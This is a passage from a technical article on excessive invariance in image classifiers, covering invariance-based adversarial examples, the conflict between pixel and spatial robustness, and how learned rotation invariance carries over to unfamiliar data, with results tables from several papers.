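The resulting image looked like B but had exactly A's logits. This worked on MNIST and on ImageNet, where all 1,000 class probabilities stayed the same. The network classified ImageNet about as well as an ordinary ResNet18, with an error of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. For ResNet152, a standard network that can't be run backwards, a gradient search produced similar images whose logits were approximately equal.

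Each of these images is also an ordinary mistake, since it looks like B and gets A's label. Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of attack can produce the same input from different starting points. Their explanation for the mistakes is that the usual cross-entropy loss gives a network no reason to use more features than it needs. To test this, they added an easy clue to the MNIST training images, either one pixel whose position gave away the class or a background texture specific to each class. The test images had no such pixel, or had shuffled backgrounds. Every network's training error was below 0.6%, but the test errors were:

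| Network | Loss | Pixel removed | Backgrounds shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible | Cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible | Cross-entropy and added terms | 34.7% | 60.0% |

Guessing gives an error of 90%. The added terms train the network so that a second classifier can't predict the label from the numbers the first classifier ignores. The paper reports an improvement of up to 38%, but that figure compares different architectures. For the same invertible network, the improvements are 22 and 14 points. None of these networks was trained with a consistency penalty, so ordinary training can make a network ignore the digit itself.

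Training for robustness can make the problem worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes were more vulnerable to these attacks than undefended ones. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this with human judges in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each of 100 MNIST digits, their program searched for the closest image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the digit. They limited either the number of pixels changed or the largest change to any pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits.

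| Type of change | At least 70% of judges agreed on a new label | Undefended network agreed with judges | Five robust networks agreed with judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (median 25) | 55% | 80% | 27–58% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | 21% | 33% | 0–19% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | 37% | 51% | 8–27% |

The last two columns count only images whose most common human label had changed. Some of the robust networks were not designed for the image changes tested, and the second row is based on few images. The undefended network also did poorly, but it did better than every robust network in every row.

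Another network came with a proof that it would label at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It kept the original label for 96 of the 100 automatically altered digits, but its labels matched the judges' on only 63. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, its labels matched the judges' on 12%. The proof is valid, but it defines the correct label as the original one, even when people see a different digit after the change.

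### Why resistance to small changes can cause this

Tramèr and colleagues trace the trade-off to how researchers define a small change. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. Shifting the same 3 sideways might change 100 pixels and leave it a 3. A classifier that must ignore any change of up to 100 pixels will also call the 5 a 3. A limit of 19 pixels avoids that mistake but does not protect against the sideways shift.

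A distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would remove the conflict. Finding one is as hard as solving the original task, because anyone who had it could classify perfectly by comparing a new image with one example of each class. This argument applies to rules that cover every change below a given size, but the conflict doesn't arise for a short list of rotations as long as each one preserves the label.

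Pixel robustness can also conflict with robustness to rotations and shifts. In a simple example, a black-and-white image has 10,000 pixels, one of which is $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the class, while the rest are 0. A linear classifier that is unaffected by shifts has to weight every pixel equally, so changing each pixel by slightly more than 0.0001 can reverse its prediction. A classifier that reads one fixed position withstands pixel changes of almost 1 but fails if the pattern shifts. A nonlinear classifier can be robust to both by using the sign of the pixel with the largest absolute value, which works under any shift and any pixel change below 0.5.

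*Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2020) proves a quantitative trade-off between spatial robustness and robustness to pixel changes in a simple statistical setting. In its experiments, spatial robustness dropped steadily as networks were trained against larger pixel changes. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes training on gradually harder examples of both kinds, which improves both kinds of robustness together. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) found that alternating between the two kinds of attack during training was critical for a good balance, but its best method still trailed networks specialised for one kind in all but one of the settings tested. The conflict is common in practice, but the example with 10,000 pixels suggests that it isn't inevitable for every task.

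### Does learned invariance carry over to unfamiliar data?

Even when invariance is the right goal, a network may learn it only for images like those in its training data. Kvinge and colleagues trained ordinary and rotation-equivariant networks on rotated digits, then measured both on other kinds of images. Augmentation, though, made the ordinary network's features fairly stable under rotation even on these unfamiliar images. They were nearly as stable as the equivariant network's and far more stable than an untrained network's.

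Measured on softmax outputs, the equivariant network was more invariant than the augmented one. The untrained network was more invariant than both, probably because its outputs barely respond to any input. Kvinge and colleagues conclude that learned invariance carries over mildly, and that equivariant architectures "may be a safer choice" where invariance is critical.

Moskalev and colleagues judged augmentation more harshly. They blended images of digits with images of clothing in increasing proportions and measured how much the softmax outputs changed under rotation. The augmented network's invariance fell quickly with even a little blending, while networks with built-in invariance or trained with a penalty stayed nearly invariant at every proportion.

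The penalised networks were less sensitive to all changes, so some of their stability on strange images may be general insensitivity. Kvinge and colleagues applied the same caution to untrained networks. For rotations, the penalised networks also kept less of their original accuracy on blended images than the networks with built-in invariance did.

Augmentation doesn't have to fail this way. In Duan and Montúfar's linear networks, augmentation and built-in invariance have the same best solution, which is invariant on all inputs, even unfamiliar ones. Nonlinear networks have no such guarantee, and Duan and Montúfar found that more flexible ones had more trouble learning invariance from data. They suggest that enough training data may overcome this.

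Measuring accuracy doesn't answer the question for a network's features. In 2026, Sevetlidis compared classifiers of bird photographs and found that different training constraints produced different internal features at similar accuracy. Testing the network on transformed versions of the new data is more informative.

Transformations not seen in training cause similar problems. In 2020, Wang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on clockwise rotations of up to 60 degrees, then tested them on anticlockwise ones. The table compares their accuracy with that of an Equivariant Transformer Network, which is designed to handle rotations.

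| Network | 15° anticlockwise | 30° | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rotation augmentation | 65.0 | 38.7 | 25.7 | 22.0 |
| Worst-case augmentation | 45.7 | 38.4 | 34.8 | 33.8 |
| Worst-case augmentation with penalty | 67.7 | 48.5 | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| Equivariant Transformer Network | 75.8 | 63.2 | 48.4 | 38.6 |

Training on clockwise rotations lowered accuracy at 15 degrees anticlockwise by 19 points, and adding the penalty raised it above its original level. But the penalised network was 40.1% accurate at 60 degrees anticlockwise, compared with 88.2% at 60 degrees clockwise.

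### Choosing which invariance to impose

The simplest safeguard is to use only transformations that preserve every label, and to check the most extreme ones by eye. *Learning Invariant Weights in Neural Networks* (2022) instead learns the range of transformations from the training data. It scores each candidate range by a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training data averaged over the possible weights. A range that forces 6s and 9s to have the same output makes their labels less probable, so it scores worse. The method needs no separate validation set, and it selected suitable ranges on versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

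Penalizing every class over the same range of transformations can be too strict. A half-turn makes a 6 look like a 9, but an 8 still looks like an 8. Since the training labels are known, a penalty could apply half-turns only to the 8s, leaving the network free to separate upright 6s from 9s. This can't help with an upside-down 6 at test time, because it looks the same as an upright 9.

Building the invariance into the classifier gives stronger guarantees. The method in *Training or Architecture?* (2021) rotates every input to a standard orientation before classifying it, so all rotated versions of an input get the same classification. The guarantee is exact for three-dimensional point clouds, but rotating an image on a pixel grid introduces small errors. *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018) found that rotation-equivariant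 networks were much less vulnerable to geometric attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. However, an architecture that ignores half-turns still confuses 6s with 9s, and its designer can't weaken the constraint as they could by lowering a penalty's weight.

Augmentation with harmless changes can also reduce excessive invariance. MNIST digits are centred and upright, so crude features such as the number of bright pixels help predict the class and persist under large pixel changes. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against pixel changes, they also slightly rotated and shifted the digits, which makes these features less reliable. The resulting networks agreed with the human judges more often, but those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended network.
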